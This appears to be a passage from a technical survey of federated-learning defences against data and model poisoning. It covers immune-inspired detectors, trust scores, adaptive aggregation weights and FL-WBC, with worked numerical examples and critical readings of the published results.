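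The third step preserves progress, since most mutations make a good detector worse. Clever Algorithms' *Clonal Selection Algorithm* includes a sample program that stores each candidate as a string of bits and flips each bit with probability $e^{-2.5a}$, where $a$ is the affinity on a scale from 0 to 1. This flips about 8 per cent of the bits in the best candidate and about 29 per cent in one with an affinity of 0.5. The fifth step helps when small mutations can no longer improve a detector but a very different one would fit better.

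In the earlier two-number example, a client that relabelled its 7s as 1s sent the update (−0.6, 0.5). The detector at (−0.5, 0.5) is 0.1 away, so the server copies it. Suppose mutation moves one copy to (−0.58, 0.49) and another to (−0.45, 0.56). The first is 0.02 from the attack and becomes a memory cell. The second is 0.16 away, further than its parent, so the server discards it.

Some rounds later, a new client makes the same flip on different images and sends (−0.5, 0.7). This is 0.22 from the memory cell, within the matching radius of 0.5, so the server flags the client on its first appearance. De Castro and Von Zuben describe the same effect in the body, where memory of one antigen speeds up the response to others with a similar structure. Immunologists call this cross-reaction, and vaccination depends on it. However, the client that relabelled 7s as 9s would still pass, because it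 sent (−0.6, −0.2), which is 0.69 from the memory cell.

The server may not need to clone and mutate detectors. B cells have to find a fit by trial and error because the body cannot read an antigen's shape, but a server already has the poisoned update as a list of numbers and could store it directly as an exact match. Cloning and mutation make more sense when one detector has to cover several variants of an attack. De Castro and Von Zuben wanted a small set of high-quality solutions, and a small store is quicker to search. Even then, averaging the known variants would be an obvious alternative and take much less computation.

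Either method needs a confirmed attack, so a signature store is empty until something else has identified the first poisoned client.

### RAILS, a memory for altered images

The University of Michigan's Robust Adversarial Immune-inspired Learning System uses clonal selection alongside a neural network. Wang, Chen and colleagues (*RAILS*, 2021) designed it to counter evasion attacks, in which the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters an input so that the finished model misclassifies it. Michigan Engineering's *Immune to hacks* gives the example of stickers on a stop sign that confuse a self-driving car.

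When RAILS receives an image, it finds the most similar training images in each class, comparing the features that the network computes, and takes the same number from each class. The starting population therefore contains as many 7s as 1s even if the input is a 7 that an attacker has altered to look like a 1. RAILS copies these images with random changes and breeds them for up to 50 generations on MNIST. Images closer to the input are more likely to become parents. Each offspring combines the pixels of two parents from the same class, sometimes with added noise, and inherits their label.

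At the end, the 5 per cent of images closest to the input vote on its class. They correspond to plasma cells, the short-lived B cells that fight the current infection. RAILS also stores the closest 25 per cent as memory. It stores more images than it uses for voting because the next attack will probably differ a little from this one, and the closest matches alone would cover few variants.

On MNIST images altered by a strong attack, an ordinary network classified 1 per cent correctly. A classifier that looks up similar training images at each layer of the network classified 71 per cent correctly, and RAILS 77 per cent. None of these results involved memory of past attacks. To test memory, Wang and colleagues added 3,000 stored images to the training data, an increase of 5 per cent, and altered another 1,000 test images. The accuracy of the look-up classifier rose from 68.3 to 70.6 per cent,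 and its accuracy on unaltered images stayed at 98.5 per cent. This small gain came from a single cycle of learning, and the test does not show whether further cycles would add to it.

The team also compared RAILS with B cells from immunised mice. In the paper, both learning curves rise, dip and rise again, but the biological one is a smoothed line through five measurements over ten days. Michigan Engineering quotes Alfred Hero, who co-led the work, as saying that the two curves were exactly the same, which is a stronger claim than the paper supports. A similar curve also does not show that RAILS is a better defence.

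RAILS does not defend against label flipping in the sense used in federated learning. Wang and colleagues use the term to mean that an altered image receives the wrong prediction. They think the method could be applied to other kinds of attack, but they tested it only against evasion. RAILS currently relies on correct training labels. If a poisoned client's 7s were labelled as 1s in the training data, they would enter the population as 1s, pass that label to their offspring and vote for it.

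A federated version of RAILS would have to breed local updates instead of images, with "honest" and "poisoned" as the classes. The server would need labelled examples of both, which it rarely has. It would also have to measure similarity in a model that changes every round, while the network in RAILS stays fixed during the search. The wider band for memory is the easiest idea to transfer. A server could use a strict match to decide when to act against a client and a looser one to decide what to store.

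### A running trust score

A conduct record can be as simple as one number per client. Suppose that in each round the server gives every participant a score $s$ between 0 (certainly poisoned) and 1 (certainly honest), and updates the client's trust by the rule

$$T_{\text{new}}=0.8\,T_{\text{old}}+0.2\,s$$

If a client with a trust of 1 begins to score 0, its trust falls to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and then 0.41. It drops below 0.5 only after four rounds in which the client takes part. If the server selects one client in ten each round, four appearances take about 40 rounds of training.

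The defence responds slowly because it tolerates mistakes. If a test gives poisoned clients a 0 in six rounds out of ten and honest clients a 0 in two out of ten, a single result is weak evidence, since one honest client in five also fails. But over many rounds, the trust of poisoned clients settles around 0.4 and that of honest clients around 0.8, so a threshold of 0.6 separates most of them.

This works only if the mistakes are random. An honest client with very few 7s may fail the same test every round because its data are always unusual. The server's trust in it then falls towards 0, as it would for an attacker, and each further failure reinforces the wrong judgement.

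Under this rule, a client can also recover as easily as it is penalised. A single score of 1 raises a client from 0.41 to 0.53. An attacker can avoid even that wait by registering again under a new identity, which erases its record. A signature store does not have this weakness, because it compares updates regardless of who sent them.

### Client histories in FLARE and LSH-FL

Two recent federated defences use client history, though neither is modelled on the immune system. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) gives every client a reputation between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. The server calculates this reputation from three scores and later uses it to set the client's weight.

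The consistency score measures whether a client's update points in the same direction as the average of its own past updates. The anomaly score compares the update with those of the other clients in the same round and falls once the distance from their mean passes a limit. The third score is higher for clients that take part often and respond at a regular speed. The server changes the importance of the three scores from round to round, favouring those that best separate clients with good histories from those with bad ones.

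A second rule makes trust easier to lose than to gain. Reputation rises by 0.05 after good behaviour and falls by 0.15 after suspicious behaviour, so a client needs three good rounds to make up for one bad one. The tests included attackers who behaved honestly 70 per cent of the time. Over ten rounds, such a client gains 0.35 and loses 0.45 if the server notices every attack. But a client that attacks in fewer than a quarter of its rounds gains more reputation than it loses, even if the server catches every attempt. It is also unclear how much this rule matters, because the published pseudocode recalculates a client's reputation from the three scores whenever the server selects that client, which overwrites the running total.

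Younesi and colleagues simulated 100 clients with non-IID data over 200 rounds, with ten clients taking part in each round. Label-flipping clients replaced every label with the next one, so a 3 became a 4 and a 9 became a 0. The table gives the accuracy of the global model with 20 per cent malicious clients, with and without their reputation decay rule. SVHN is a set of house numbers from street photographs, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs.

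| Attack | Dataset | Full FLARE | Without reputation decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | MNIST | 91.7% | 87.0% |
| Label flipping | CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 83.5% |
| Label flipping | SVHN | 83.7% | 81.4% |
| Alternating honest and malicious rounds | MNIST | 92.5% | 84.7% |
| Alternating honest and malicious rounds | CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 80.2% |
| Alternating honest and malicious rounds | SVHN | 83.7% | 79.1% |

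Removing the rule does more harm when attackers alternate, as expected for a rule meant to stop clients from winning back trust. The benefit of history is harder to explain when a client flips labels from the first round, because the consistency score compares the client with its own past and a persistent attacker is consistent. Yet dropping this score lowered performance by about four points on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under label flipping. The paper's discussion attributes the score's benefit to a check on whether updates harm the model's accuracy, but the formula contains no such check.

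FLARE did badly against ALIE, an attack in which colluding clients estimate what honest updates look like and keep their own within the normal range. Accuracy was 29.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 22.6 per cent on SVHN. The paper also reports detection scores of 0.79 to 0.93 under label flipping, where 1 is perfect. These scores deserve some caution, because the same table gives 0.958 for MNIST when there were no attackers to detect. Its ALIE scores also match the accuracy figures digit for digit, which suggests that the detection scores may measure how well the model classifies images.

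The other defence is LSH-FL (Long-Short Historical Gradient Federated Learning), which Wang, Mi and colleagues developed at Beihang University and described in *Enhancing poisoning attack mitigation in federated learning* (2025). Frontiers Journals' *Enhancing Poisoning Attack Mitigation in Federated Learning* (2026) describes its two parts. Each client adds random noise to its recent gradients before uploading them, which protects privacy and is meant to stop attackers from hiding among recent updates. The server then checks the uploads against long-term gradient trends and removes abnormal updates.

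According to Frontiers Journals' *New Defense Strategy for Federated Learning, Capping Accuracy Loss at 0.47%* (2025), label flipping reduced accuracy on MNIST by 0.47 per cent with LSH-FL and by more than 3 per cent with earlier defences, including MultiKrum. On CIFAR-10, LSH-FL's loss stayed below 4 per cent with half the clients malicious, whereas Krum and MultiKrum failed once attackers exceeded 40 per cent. The CIFAR-10 result is more striking because the server can no longer assume an honest majority when half the clients are malicious. Both results come from a press release by the journal's publisher. The release does not give the share of attackers in the MNIST test, and MNIST is the easiest of the four datasets used.

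LSH-FL relies on clients to add noise. A data poisoner who runs the normal software will add it, but an attacker who controls the software can leave it out. FLARE also has clients add noise, so the server scores only noisy updates. Removing the noise lowered FLARE's accuracy by 1.8 points on average, although noise normally makes a model less accurate.

Histories also take up storage space. To compute FLARE's consistency score, the server must keep an average update for every client. With 100 clients and the 11.2 million parameters of the CIFAR-10 model, that is more than a billion numbers. A signature store instead grows with the number of known attacks, and it only needs to contain the features chosen for comparison.

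### When the memory is out of date or wrong

Both kinds of memory depend on the future resembling the past, but during training it often does not. Younesi and colleagues found that honest updates varied 2.3 times as much in early rounds as after the model had converged. The share of honest updates with a cosine similarity above 0.85, where 1 means the same direction, reached 95 per cent only after convergence. A change of direction in the early rounds is therefore weak evidence that someone has compromised a client. FLARE multiplies the importance of the consistency score by 0.8 early in training and by 1.5 later.

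Attack signatures change too, because the errors a false label produces depend on the model's current predictions. As shown earlier, the error at an output neuron is the predicted probability, minus 1 if the neuron represents the labelled class. For an image of a 7 labelled as a 1, an untrained model gives each digit a probability of about 0.1, so the errors at the neurons for "7" and "1" are about 0.1 and −0.9. A well-trained model might give "7" a probability of 0.98 and "1" 0.01, so the errors become 0.98 and −0.99.

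The two traces are 0.88 apart, so a signature stored in the first round with a matching radius of 0.5 would miss the identical attack later. But the signs are still positive for the true class and negative for the false one. A signature that recorded only the signs at each neuron would keep matching the attack for longer, but it would also match more honest clients, such as those with many 1s and hardly any 7s.

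A wrong signature does more lasting damage than a stale one. In the earlier example, an honest client with many 1s and few 7s set off a false alarm with its update (0.2, 0.9). If the server stores that update as an attack, it will also flag a second honest client that sends (0.3, 0.8), and every later client with similar data. Clonal selection can make this worse if the server treats each match as another confirmed attack, because it will then clone and refine the detector until it fits these honest clients more closely. CLONALG's rule that only a better match may replace a memory cell does not prevent this, since "better" means closer to the supposed attack.

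A mistaken entry in a conduct record affects only one client, which can in principle recover. Under FLARE's rates, three good rounds cancel one false alarm. But the client has to take part again to recover, and FLARE is more likely to select clients with high reputations. A client with permanently unusual data may trigger another false alarm even if it is selected.

One remedy is for the server to lower the influence of old scores, as the 0.8 in the trust rule does, or to delete any signature that has matched nothing for a set number of rounds. This removes stale entries, but an attacker can wait until its record has faded and then attack again. A wrong signature that keeps matching honest clients also stays in memory, because each false alarm counts as a match.

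The server therefore needs to re-test its stored signatures to find any that are wrong. Every few rounds, it could compare them with fresh updates that it knows to be honest and delete any that match, just as negative selection screens new detectors. De Castro and Von Zuben report a dispute over whether immune memory cells rest between infections or remain partly active in response to traces of antigen that persist in the body. Re-testing loosely resembles the second view. Each re-test needs a fresh sample of honest updates, including some from clients with rare data. Otherwise, signatures that wrongly exclude those clients would pass every test.

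Without such a sample, the server can at least delete each signature after a fixed time, however often it has matched. The server will have to detect an attack again after deleting a correct signature, but if it kept a wrong one, it might exclude the same honest clients until training ends.

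## How is suspicion turned into a weight for each local model?

Once the server has compared features and consulted its memory, it has a suspicion score $s_k$ for each client $k$. It then has to decide how much of that client's update to let into the global model. Federated averaging gives each client a share proportional to its number of training examples, $n_k$. A defence can keep this scheme and multiply each count by a factor $g(s_k)$ that falls as suspicion rises:

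$$\alpha_k=\frac{n_k\,g(s_k)}{\sum_j n_j\,g(s_j)}$$

The division makes the shares $\alpha_k$ add up to one. If $g$ is 1 for every client, the result is ordinary federated averaging. In adaptive weighting, the server recalculates the shares each round from the latest scores.

### Excluding a client or reducing its share

*Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) distinguishes defences that filter updates from defences that re-weight them. The formula covers both. A filter sets $g$ to 1 below a threshold of suspicion and to 0 above it, while re-weighting lowers $g$ gradually as suspicion rises. MultiKrum filters updates, while FLTrust re-weights them. In FLTrust, the server computes its own update from a small clean dataset and gives more weight to client updates that more closely resemble it.

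Some rules produce graded weights without a separate detector. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, describes one that replaces the weighted mean with a weighted geometric median, the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to all updates. Weiszfeld's algorithm finds this point by averaging repeatedly, each time dividing each update's weight by its distance from the previous estimate. This amounts to using distance as the suspicion score and setting $g(s)=1/s$. *Dynamic Defense Against Byzantine Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) instead weights clients by rank, using a rule that changes during training.

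Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data each send a change to one parameter. Seven honest clients push it by +1, and three clients with flipped labels push it by −1. The plain average is 0.4. If the server sets $g$ to 0.2 for the three attackers and leaves it at 1 for the others, the average becomes

$$\frac{7\times 1-3\times 0.2}{7+3\times 0.2}=\frac{6.4}{7.6}\approx 0.84$$

Now suppose the server also mistakes one honest client with rare data for an attacker and treats it in the same way.

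| Rule | Average, only attackers suspected | Average, one honest client also suspected | That client's share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.40 | 0.40 | 10%, 10% |
| Factor of 0.2 for suspects | 0.84 | 0.82 | 13%, 3% |
| Exclusion of suspects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14%, 0% |

Misjudging the honest client barely changes the average, and excluding it does not change the average at all, because the client was pushing the parameter in the same direction as the other honest clients. The harm is to what the model can learn only from that client. Suppose a second parameter matters only for the client's rare cases, so the client pushes it by +1 and all other clients send 0. The global model then moves by 0.13 per round if the server trusts the client and by 0.03 if it does not, so learning takes more than four times as many rounds without that trust. If the server excludes the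 client, the model never learns these cases.

Overall accuracy can hide this harm. If the rare cases make up 2 per cent of the test set and accuracy on them falls from 90 to 40 per cent, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point.

Graded weighting thus limits the damage of a false positive, but it leaves the three attackers with about 8 per cent of the new model. An attacker who can alter the update could make up for a factor of 0.2 by sending an update several times as long. Graded weights therefore work better against data poisoners, who cannot do this, or when combined with a limit on the length of updates.

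*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of federations with only a few hospitals, points out that when a robust rule weights clients by their sample counts $n_k$, its breaking point depends on the attackers' share of the data rather than their number. If a single poisoned hospital holds 60 per cent of the data, multiplying its weight by 0.2 still leaves it with 23 per cent of the new model. Excluding the hospital would also lose whatever the model could have learned from its correct records. The study therefore separates the damage done by an attack from the unavoidable loss of the attacker's honest data.

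### Fixed and adaptive thresholds

A fixed threshold is a suspicion score that the designer chooses in advance, such as 0.5. It is easy to explain to clients, but the scale of the scores changes during training. Honest updates vary more early on, so a threshold that suits the last rounds may exclude many honest clients in the first ones.

An adaptive threshold depends on the current scores. Justine, Manamohan and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmShield*, use trust scores, which are high for clients that appear honest, and set the threshold at

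$$\tau=\mu-\beta\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the mean trust in the round, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\beta$ is a constant. Only clients with trust above $\tau$ contribute to the global model. A larger $\beta$ makes the rule more lenient.

If seven clients have a trust score of 0.9 and three attackers have 0.3, the mean is 0.72 and the standard deviation 0.27. With $\beta=1$, the threshold is about 0.45 and the server excludes the attackers. With $\beta=2$, it is 0.17 and everyone passes. The attackers' low scores widen the spread, which helps lower the threshold. If six of the ten clients were attackers, the threshold would be 0.25 even with $\beta=1$, and all six would pass.

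The rule can also exclude a client when there is no attack. If nine clients have a trust of 0.9 and the tenth has 0.8, the threshold with $\beta=1$ is 0.86, and the server drops the tenth client despite having little reason to suspect it. A fixed floor would prevent this by never letting the server exclude a client whose trust was above, say, 0.6.

### AdaAggRL

A designer can let the server learn the threshold and weights instead of choosing them by hand. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning*, do this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from a numerical reward. Their method, AdaAggRL, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025. It relies on the fact that an honest client trains on the same data throughout, so the data inferred from its updates should look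 similar each time it takes part, whereas the data inferred from an attacker's fabricated updates change erratically.

The server cannot see the data, so it estimates them by gradient inversion. It starts with 16 blank images and adjusts them for 30 steps until training on them would produce roughly the update that the client sent. A separate image network then turns the reconstructed images into features. From these the server computes four scores for each client:

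- how well the reconstructed images reproduce the client's update;
- how similar they are to those from the client's previous appearance;
- how similar they are to the average over all clients in the round;
- how similar the client's previous images are to that average.

The learned policy outputs four mixing weights, which add up to one, and a number $b$ between 0 and 1. The mixing weights combine the four scores into one, and $b$ sets the threshold as a fraction of the highest combined score in the round. A client at or below the threshold gets a weight of zero. A client above it gets its combined score $w_k$ as its weight, reduced for past offences:

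$$\frac{w_k}{\lambda^{h_k}}$$

The count $h_k$ rises by one each time the client fails the threshold and falls by one each time it passes, to a minimum of zero. With $\lambda=2$, a client that has failed three times in a row gets a quarter of its normal weight the next time it passes, then half, then full weight. AdaAggRL therefore combines exclusion, graded weights and a record of past behaviour. The weight does not depend on the dataset size $n_k$, so a client cannot gain weight by overstating how much data it has. The published formula does not rescale the weights after these reductions. An implementation would have to, because AdaAggRL averages whole local models rather than just updates, and the global model's parameters would otherwise shrink every time the server penalised a client.

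The reward is the fall in the global model's loss from one round to the next. Wang and colleagues trained the policy in a simulated federation that included attackers. Their tests used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and a tenth of the clients took part in each of 500 rounds. All four attacks were model poisoning. The table gives accuracy on MNIST with non-IID data, where about half of each client's images showed the same digit.

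| Defence | Enlarged updates | Updates turned against the honest direction | Updates optimised each round | Attack learned by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaAggRL | 96.1% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
| FLTrust | 94.9% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 43.8% |
| Krum | 92.7% | 76.1% | 92.6% | 15.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 9.7% | 94.5% | 10.3% | 15.6% |

AdaAggRL's lead over the best of the other defences is small for the three hand-designed attacks and very large for the learned one. The same holds on CIFAR-10, where Krum came within about five points of AdaAggRL on the hand-designed attacks but fell to 9 per cent under the learned attack. This result needs qualifying because the attacker adapted only to a preliminary version of AdaAggRL, and the defenders then retrained their policy on the improved attack. Many of the other defences' scores under the learned attack, including 0.4375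 and 0.1563, are also multiples of 1/32 to four decimal places, which suggests that they come from small test batches.

The tests did not include label flipping, and there is reason to doubt that the method would catch it. A client that relabels its 7s as 1s in every round has stable data, so its reconstructed images should resemble the previous ones. Wang and colleagues observed something similar with enlarged updates, which implied abnormal but steady data, so they added the comparisons with the average client. But those comparisons use features of the images, not the labels, and label flipping changes only the labels.

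With no attack, AdaAggRL was about as accurate as federated averaging on IID data and slightly more accurate on non-IID data, so false positives did no visible harm overall. In the ten-client example, however, the harm falls on individual clients, and the AdaAggRL paper does not report accuracy for each client.

Gradient inversion raises a privacy concern because researchers developed it to show that updates can reveal training data. Wang and colleagues reply that so few images and steps produce nothing recognisable. Going from 10 to 50 steps raised accuracy on MNIST only from 95.5 to 96.6 per cent, so a server has little to gain from running more, but clients would still have to trust it not to.

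Nothing in AdaAggRL comes from immunology. Its count of past offences resembles immune memory, but any reputation system keeps such a count. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) learns the weights without reinforcement learning, by alternately optimising the weights and the model's parameters while holding the other fixed. *FedStrategist* (2025) trains an agent, as AdaAggRL does, but the agent only chooses among existing aggregation rules, based on how similar and how spread out the updates are. In its tests with five attackers among 20 clients, Krum failed completely when data differed strongly between clients, and no fixed rule was best in every setting.

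### FedGP and SwarmShield

FedGP evolves the whole aggregation rule instead of using suspicion scores. *FedGP Resilience*, by Pacioni, Muller and colleagues, uses genetic programming, which evolves formulas by mutation and selection. Each formula combines the clients' parameters with operations such as the mean, the median, subtraction and division. With ten clients, one formula might average clients 2 and 5 with the median of clients 1, 4 and 7, leaving out the other five.

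In each round the server keeps a population of 50 formulas. It builds a global model with each formula, measures that model's accuracy on a validation set and lets the formulas that produced more accurate models reproduce. Mutation alters part of a formula, and crossover exchanges parts between two formulas. After ten generations the server applies the best one. A poisoned client loses influence because formulas that leave it out produce more accurate global models.

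The method here actually uses variation, inheritance and selection, but these come from the evolution of species, not the immune system. The closest immune process is clonal selection, which has no crossover because a B cell copies itself without a partner.

Pacioni and colleagues tested FedGP on images of clothing and of bowel tissue, with ten clients whose data differed strongly. One or three of the clients flipped labels. FedGP had the best average rank in every test, although with three attackers on the clothing images its lead over FedNova was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). FedNova is a form of averaging that corrects for unequal amounts of local training. None of the three baselines (FedNova, federated averaging and FedProx) was designed to resist poisoning, so the tests cannot show whether FedGP is better than a simple median. FedGP was 14 times slower than federated averaging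 on the tissue images and 29 times slower on the clothing images.

FedGP also needs a clean and representative validation set, which raises the sampling problem described earlier. The set in these tests contained all classes, but if a validation set lacks a hospital's unusual patients, selection does not penalise a formula that ignores that hospital's model.

SwarmShield takes its name from Swarm Learning, a framework in which participants merge their models without a central server. Its mechanism does not imitate a swarm or an immune system. In each round, the participants elect a leader using past trust scores stored on a blockchain. The leader collects the last layers of each local model, compresses them with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, and groups similar ones.

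The leader then updates each participant's trust with a running average, like the trust rule described earlier. The score for the round is $1-d/d_{\max}$, where $d$ is the participant's distance from the centre of the main group and $d_{\max}$ is the largest such distance in the round. Participants also lose trust if their parameters do not match a digital fingerprint they published beforehand. The leader averages the participants' models in proportion to trust, leaving out those whose trust is below the threshold $\tau$. Excluded participants can return after a grace period if their behaviour improves.

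The leader does the work of a server for one round, so the design mainly avoids giving that role permanently to one machine. The score can penalise honest participants, because the participant furthest from the centre always scores 0 for the round, even if everyone is honest and all the models are close together. An honest participant with rare data may score 0 every round.

The reported tests are hard to interpret. In the main test, three machines, one of them malicious, trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives average accuracy.

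| Condition | Without SwarmShield | With SwarmShield |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 58.6% | 58.0% |
| Label flipping | 59.3% | 71.5% |

Label flipping did not lower the accuracy of the undefended model, so there was no lost accuracy to recover. With SwarmShield, the model did 13.5 points better under attack than with no attack. Removing an attacker's influence should not produce such a gain, so some other difference between the runs probably explains it. On images of skin lesions, SwarmShield raised accuracy under label flipping by 0.9 points.

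On heart recordings with two possible labels, accuracy under label flipping was 40.8 per cent without SwarmShield and 2.0 per cent with it. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so the defended model had learned to choose the wrong label almost every time. Justine and colleagues explain that mislabelled data produce normal-looking updates, which the defence misses. That would explain why the defence didn't help, but not why it made accuracy so much worse. More likely, the weighting favoured the poisoned participant over the honest ones. In another test, accuracy under label flipping was 81.6 per cent when 30 per cent of participants were malicious and 2.4 per cent when half were.

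### Missed attacks and false positives

A stricter threshold misses fewer attacks but produces more false positives. In the ten-client example, with a factor of 0.2 for suspects, overlooking one of the three attackers lowers the average from 0.84 to 0.67, while suspecting one honest client lowers it only to 0.82. A designer who tunes the threshold for overall accuracy will tend to make it strict, because false positives harm only a few clients and barely lower that accuracy.

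Falsely accused clients often have unusual data. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites work by Touat and colleagues showing that classical robust methods may filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, which particularly affects minority groups. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists other consequences for a falsely accused client, including a damaged reputation, exclusion from later tasks and lost payments. It urges developers to consider whether excluding a legitimate client does more harm than missing an attacker.

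In *Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness*, Alavi, Akhoundi and Kouchmeshki (2025) compare over-strict quarantine to autoimmunity. Their experiment used a single model, not federated learning. They corrupted 5 per cent of the MNIST training images by inverting the colours and randomising the labels, and gave less weight to images that fell below a confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.1 the system detected no corrupted images, but the attack did almost no harm, as the model's test error was about 1.4 per cent. At 0.2 and above the system detected every corrupted image but also flagged nearly all the clean ones, and the error rose to 90 per cent or more.

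An adaptive threshold found 60 to 70 per cent of the corrupted images with a precision above 0.2, so up to four in five flagged images were clean. Alavi and colleagues describe the threshold as a form of immune balance, in which the system becomes less strict when it flags too many images. But their printed rule raises the confidence threshold when too many images fall below it, which would flag even more.

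Their best model had an eleventh output for corrupted images and rejected 4.9 per cent of the images with perfect precision and recall. But they had trained it on images corrupted in the same way and labelled as corrupted, and a federated server seldom has such examples.

A better test can sometimes reject more malicious updates and fewer honest ones. *FUSE* (2026) studies a form of federated learning that gives extra weight to clients with a high loss, meaning those for whom the global model works badly. A defence can easily mistake these clients for attackers. One that screened updates by their length rejected 61 to 69 per cent of malicious updates, along with 22 to 36 per cent of the honest updates with the highest loss. Under its worst attack, it rejected 92 per cent of those honest updates. FUSE's screen rejected 86 to 99.8 per cent of malicious updates and at most 9.7 per cent of the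 high-loss honest ones.

Researchers can count both kinds of error in a simulation because they know which clients they poisoned. A deployed server does not have this information, so it can count the clients it excludes but not how many of them were honest.

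## How do defences modelled on vaccines and white blood cells work?

The defences described so far judge local models as they arrive, but do not repair the global model if an attack gets through. Two defences with immunological names do more than filter. FL-WBC (White Blood Cell for Federated Learning) has honest clients repair a global model that is already poisoned. RECESS, described in its paper as a vaccine, has the server send each client a test and judge the response. FL-WBC appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, and RECESS in 2023.

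### Why the damage outlasts the attack

*FL-WBC* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) begins with an experiment on two aggregation rules, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. Ten clients took part in each round, and in some rounds up to five of them were malicious. The attackers tried to make the global model mislabel one chosen image. With five attackers, neither rule reliably blocked the attack, and the model kept mislabelling the image in later rounds, even though the attackers had stopped.

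To study this, Sun and colleagues defined the attack's effect on the parameters after round $t$ as

$$\delta_t=w_t^{\text{clean}}-w_t$$

where $w_t$ is the actual global model and $w_t^{\text{clean}}$ is the model that training would have produced if the malicious clients had behaved honestly throughout. A real server cannot compute $\delta_t$, because it has no attack-free run to compare with. But it is possible to estimate how $\delta_t$ changes during rounds without attackers. If $K$ clients with equal weights each take $J$ training steps at learning rate $\eta$, then approximately

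$$\delta_t\approx\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\prod_{i=1}^{J}\left(\mathbf{1}-\eta H_{t,i}^{k}\right)\right]\delta_{t-1}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix and $H_{t,i}^{k}$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of client $k$'s loss. It measures the curvature of the loss, or how the gradient changes as the parameters change.

Suppose an attack has shifted two parameters by 0.5 each. The loss has a curvature of 20 in the first and is flat in the second. At a learning rate of 0.01, each honest training step multiplies the first shift by $1-0.01\times 20=0.8$, which reduces it to about 0.05 after ten steps. The second shift stays at 0.5 however long the honest clients train, because the loss on their data does not depend on that parameter.

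The kernel of a matrix is the set of directions in which the matrix has no effect. Sun and colleagues concluded that an attack persists when its effect lies in the kernel of the honest clients' Hessians. In their tests, more than 60 per cent of the Hessian's entries were zero in most training steps, which leaves many directions in which an attack can persist. They expect more such directions when data are non-IID, because a client whose data cover only a few classes trains only some of the parameters.

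The appendix to *FL-WBC* tests this explanation on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. The team measured the average of $H\delta$ after each of ten attacks. It was 3.56 after the first attack, which wore off quickly, and at most 0.07 after the other nine, which lasted. The team then gave the attackers an extra training term that pushed $H\delta$ towards zero. This lowered the average for the first attack to 1.06 and made that attack last longer. The second test is more convincing because it changes the supposed cause and observes the effect. It also shows attackers how to make their attacks last longer.

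### Adding noise where honest training does nothing

FL-WBC runs on the clients because the Hessians depend on the clients' data, which the server has no access to. A full Hessian is still too large to compute, since a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. FL-WBC instead uses a rough substitute, the change in each parameter's gradient from one training step to the next. If the change is small, the client treats the loss as flat in that parameter.

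After each ordinary training step, an honest client does the following:

1. It draws a random number for every parameter from a Laplace distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but produces extreme values more often. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is $s$.
2. It compares the size of each random number with the change in that parameter's gradient since the previous step.
3. If the random number is at least as large as the change, the client multiplies it by the learning rate and adds it to the parameter. Otherwise it leaves the parameter alone.

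Suppose the gradient for one parameter has moved from 0.50 to 0.10 and the client draws 0.3. The change of 0.4 is larger than the draw, so the client adds nothing. For another parameter, the gradient has moved from 0.02 to 0.03 and the draw is −0.2, so the client adds $0.01\times(-0.2)=-0.002$. Over many steps and clients, these small random changes should dislodge the attacker's setting while hardly affecting what honest training has learned. The client must also store two earlier copies of its model.

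The change in a gradient between steps is an imperfect substitute for the Hessian. A gradient can stay the same because the parameter has barely moved, even if the loss curves steeply, so FL-WBC will add noise to some parameters that matter. The gradient can also change because the two steps used different batches of examples, so FL-WBC will miss some parameters along which the loss is flat.

FL-WBC resembles white blood cells in that it treats a model after an attack has got past the server, much as the cells fight infections that have got past the skin. However, it has no detectors or memory, and it adds noise in every round whether or not there has been an attack. It is therefore closer to the innate immune system, although innate cells react to signs of infection and FL-WBC reacts only to the flatness of the loss.

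### Two guarantees

Sun and colleagues give a mathematical guarantee for robustness and another for convergence. The first is a lower bound on how far the attack's effect moves between the attack in round $a$ and a later round $T$, provided no further attack occurs:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\delta_T-\delta_a\rVert^2\ \ge\ \frac{P\,J\,s}{K}\sum_{t=a+1}^{T}\eta_t^2\,\Lambda_t$$

More noise (a larger $s$) and more local steps raise the bound. $\Lambda_t$ is a lower limit on the squared size of the attack's effect in round $t$, and $P$ is a scaling constant. The proof assumes that the noise leaves the Hessian with almost no flat directions, that the squared size of the attack's effect stays above $\Lambda_t$, and that the entries of $H\delta$ are independent with a mean of zero across clients, steps and rounds.

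The argument depends mostly on the first assumption, which is open to question. Adding noise to the parameters moves the model to a different point, but it does not change the curvature at any given point, so the new point may be just as flat. The bound also shows only that $\delta$ has moved away from where the attacker put it, not that it has shrunk. A $\delta$ of 0.5 that grows to 1.0 has moved as far as one that falls to 0. The evidence that FL-WBC removes attacks therefore has to come from experiments.

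The convergence guarantee concerns the cost of the noise. After $T$ rounds, the expected gap between the model's loss $F(w_T)$ and the lowest possible loss $F^*$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[F(w_T)]-F^*\ \le\ \frac{2\kappa}{\gamma+TJ}\left(\frac{Q+C}{\mu}+\frac{\mu\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert w_0-w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

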